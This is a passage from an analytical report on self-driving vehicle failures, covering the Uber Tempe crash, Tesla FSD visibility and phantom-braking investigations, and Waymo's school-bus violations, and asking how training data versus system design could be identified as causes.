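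Most detectors probably lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a small group of people whom the detector always misses changes the result. In this table, the detector misses everyone in that group and misses other pedestrians independently, at whatever rate keeps the overall figure at 10%:

| Share of pedestrians always missed | Misses per image, overall | Chance of missing a pedestrian ten times in a row |
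|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | About 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The ordinary miss rate is the same in every row, so a developer cannot use it to detect the difference. A tracker does not help the group that is always missed, because it needs at least one detection before it can follow a pedestrian through a gap in detections.

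A second sensor adds less independence if its model learned from the same labels. In a dataset such as nuScenes, one 3D box serves as the label for both the camera and the lidar. If annotators overlook a person, both models may learn to treat people like that as background, even though the two sensors work on different physical principles. If each model misses 10% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. If each still misses 10% overall, but both miss a particular 1% of pedestrians in every image and their other misses are independent, the joint rate rises to about 1.8%.

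System designers can answer that a safeguard doesn't have to use learned labels. A rule to brake for any solid object in the car's path works for a wheelchair, a fallen tree or a person carrying a ladder. But the rule also reacts to steel plates, exhaust fumes and stray radar echoes. Designers then add delays or filters to prevent needless braking, and these can stop the car from reacting to a real person. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how this can happen.

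### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had registered. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and its radar first picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact. This is the sequence in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

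| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
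| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The design also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the software could predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

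The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits. In that case, the system was designed to give a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully.

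The car still had enough time to stop when the lidar first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. It was roughly 50 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's limits, which allowed a deceleration of up to 7 m/s², building up by 5 m/s² each second. If the software had kept her earlier positions and predicted at that moment that she would cross, it could have stopped the car without ever recognising her as a pedestrian.

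Other safeguards were missing too. Uber's software switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene, but she was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one several months earlier. The NTSB found that the automated system had too few safety redundancies and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the operator's long distraction.

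The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that system design can make a perception error fatal, but it does not show that the training data was sound. A woman pushing a bicycle at night may have been rare in Uber's training set, and a model that classified her correctly from the start might have let the software predict her path. The *Vehicle Automation Report* does not describe the training data, so this is a guess. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while testing, so Uber's cars had many chances to record people crossing mid-block. That testimony does not establish whether annotators labelled those recordings or Uber trained on them.

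The one-second pause also makes it hard to separate the two causes. Uber designed the pause into the system because it expected false positives, and better training data might have reduced these enough to make the pause unnecessary. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph and had made many other changes.

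Uber later ran the crash again in simulation, using software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But Uber had changed the path prediction and the braking rules as well as other parts of the software, so the simulation cannot show which change mattered. Two further runs would have helped:

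| Classifier | Path prediction and braking rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | March 2018 | Collision |
| September 2018 | September 2018 | No collision in simulation |
| March 2018 | September 2018 | Not reported |
| September 2018 | March 2018 | Not reported |

The third combination would probably have avoided the collision, because the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. If the fourth had avoided it too, either repair would have been enough, and it would make little sense to call only one of the faults the cause. Even then, the better classifier might have succeeded because of a new architecture rather than new data.

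### Tesla's crashes in glare and dust

In Tempe the sensors registered the victim, but in some Tesla crashes the software never detected the vehicle ahead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. It has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. To compensate, Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

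In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, of whether that warning software works. It covers about 3.2 million cars and nine known crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that the software failed to notice common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

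Tesla told NHTSA that "data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from uniformly identifying all the relevant crashes. This limitation concerns Tesla's ability to search its own crash records, so it is not evidence of how well Tesla labelled the images used to train FSD. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) gives the same interpretation. NHTSA believes the limitation may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

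A detector may miss a car in glare for at least three reasons. The camera image may contain no trace of the car, in which case more training on camera images would not help. The car may be visible but look unlike anything in the training data, which would be a coverage gap. Or the detector may give the car a low score, and the software may then discard the detection. The cause is also hard to identify for the warning software, because if Tesla trained it on examples, it may never have learned to recognise a gradual loss of visibility.

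Showing people the recorded images would help separate these explanations. If they can point out the car ahead several seconds before impact but the detector does not report it, the images contained enough information, and more training examples might help. If people cannot find the car either, only another sensor, a lower speed or an earlier warning could have prevented the crash. People would have to view the original camera data, because compressed video might hide details that the detector could use.

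Removing radar was a design decision. Radar can measure the distance to a car through glare that blinds a camera, but it could have prevented these crashes only if the software had also relied on it when the camera detected nothing on the road. Tesla had given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA called the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and asked for the test records behind it. Those records might show how performance compared with and without radar.

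Tesla has also changed the warning software. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. However, the opening document does not specify whether the update included a retrained model, a different threshold or new rules.

### False positives and unexpected braking

Another Tesla inquiry concerned false positives. From late 2021, drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly on open roads, which many called phantom braking. NHTSA opened an investigation into about 695,000 cars in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists reports of the problem for about 25,900 of the cars (3.7%) and no collisions.

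A typical complaint described a car losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead. Slowing by 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of 0.34 g, more than the 0.25 g allowed in the US false-activation test for automatic emergency braking. However, the complaints concerned Tesla's cruise control and driver-assistance functions, which are separate systems. A car following at constant speed would come about seven metres closer during those two seconds.

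The lack of collisions supports the system-safety view. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, the cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. NHTSA closed the inquiry because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. If a truck had been close behind on an icy road, the same false positive could have caused a crash.

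Many complaints about the braking mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. Perhaps the detector had always mistaken some shadows for obstacles, but radar readings of an empty road had kept the car from braking. In that case, the false positives would have come from the training data or the model, and the removal of radar would have let them trigger the brakes. Correcting the detector or restoring the radar could then have stopped the braking.

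Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. NHTSA does not say in its account whether the updates included retrained models. Complaint counts are also a poor measure of false positives per mile, because complaints rose after a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press reports. Some of the later decline may therefore reflect less publicity.

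### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had stopped or begun to stop, but their software also had a rule against blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. After a mid-September release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and made the car drive on.

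If this explanation is right, better labels for school buses would not have prevented these violations, because the cars had recognised the buses well enough to yield, and the mistake came from prediction and from which of two rules took priority. Training data could still have contributed, since developers often train prediction models on recorded traffic, but the recall report does not mention it. Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

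Some violations may have had a different cause. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the school district in Austin, Texas, said some of the cars had not stopped at all. Those cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, which would be a perception error.

Violations also continued after the fix. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* described a video from 1 December 2025 in which a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute while students boarded.

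In early December, the Austin district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers so that Waymo could collect more data. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations in all.

The later violations show that the session did not quickly solve the problem, but they do not show that new training data failed to help. The published accounts do not report whether Waymo trained a model on the recordings, whether any such model was in the cars by the time of the later violations, or how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the session. Even if Waymo did use the recordings for training, buses in a parking lot differ from buses seen across four lanes of morning traffic.

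The immediate cause of one failure was a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. It was daylight and the weather was clear. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

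In this case the safeguard failed, because the car had stopped safely and then drove on after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. However, the request for help suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, and better training data might have made the request unnecessary. Suppose the software requests help at 10% of stopped buses and assistants answer 2% of those requests wrongly. The cars would then pass one bus in 500 for this reason, and halving either rate would prevent the same number of violations. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

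### Counting violations after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had been adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo completed the fix. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the first event that Waymo linked to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the same number of incidents had happened before and after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen to about a sixth.

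Adjusting for any growth in the fleet would make the fall in incidents even larger, while adjusting for the summer school holidays would make it smaller. The actual rate per car cannot be calculated from the published figures. The total count is hidden, according to the headline of Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that no car has passed a stopped bus, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and someone who follows it up. The first event listed in Waymo's own recall report, for example, did not lead to a citation.

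If the violations really have stopped, Waymo may have trained its models on more buses, changed its rules, given its remote assistants better instructions, or routed cars away from schools at certain hours. Any of these would stop the citations, so their absence doesn't show which change was responsible.

### What records would identify the training data as a cause

None of these investigations was designed to compare training datasets. A regulator can require a recall once it has shown that a car behaves dangerously, even if nobody knows which part of development caused the problem. Investigators therefore collect evidence about the car's behaviour, sensors and warnings. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for video and logs from each crash and for comparisons between software versions.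 NHTSA did not explicitly ask for training data in the first nine requests.

The answers could still narrow down the cause. If FSD detects cars at 150 metres in clear air and 30 metres in glare, something about glare is to blame, but the cause could be the camera or a shortage of glare in the training images. To separate these, investigators would need records from inside the development process:

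- The model's raw scores in the seconds before the incident, including those below the confidence threshold. A missed car with a steady score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.5 suggests a different repair from one with a score of 0.01.
- The exact version of the training data and its labels, with a count of comparable examples. For Tempe, these would be people pushing bicycles at night, and for Austin, buses with extended stop arms seen from the opposite lanes.
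- The recorded sensor data and the old software in a form that still runs, so that engineers can replace one component at a time and replay the incident.
- The number of similar situations that the cars handled correctly, without which nobody can tell a rare lapse from a consistent blind spot.

The number of examples in a dataset does not show whether the training data is adequate unless someone also checks the labels. School bus warning lights flash, for example, so the lamps are dark in many single images. An annotator who sees one image at a time could easily label active signals as inactive, and a dataset with thousands of buses could then train the model to misread their signals. Showing annotators a few seconds of video would prevent this mistake.

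Engineers could use those records to run the retraining comparison described earlier, giving some models the corrected or added examples and others the same number of unrelated new ones. They would then replay the incident and a set of similar scenes that none of the models had been trained on, keeping the rest of the car's software unchanged. If the car stopped in most of the scenes with the models given the relevant examples, and in none with the others, better data would have prevented the failure.

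That result would not rule out faults in the rest of the system. The woman killed in Tempe might have survived with better training data, with software that kept a record of her past positions, or with an attentive operator. Developers can usefully compare repairs by how many other incidents each would prevent and how many new false alarms it would cause. Keeping past positions would protect every kind of pedestrian that the classifier fails to recognise consistently, while extra images of people with bicycles would mainly protect people with bicycles. But if the sensors detect a person and the software discards every detection because the score is too low, the tracker has no positions to keep, and the repair has to begin with the model, its threshold or its data.
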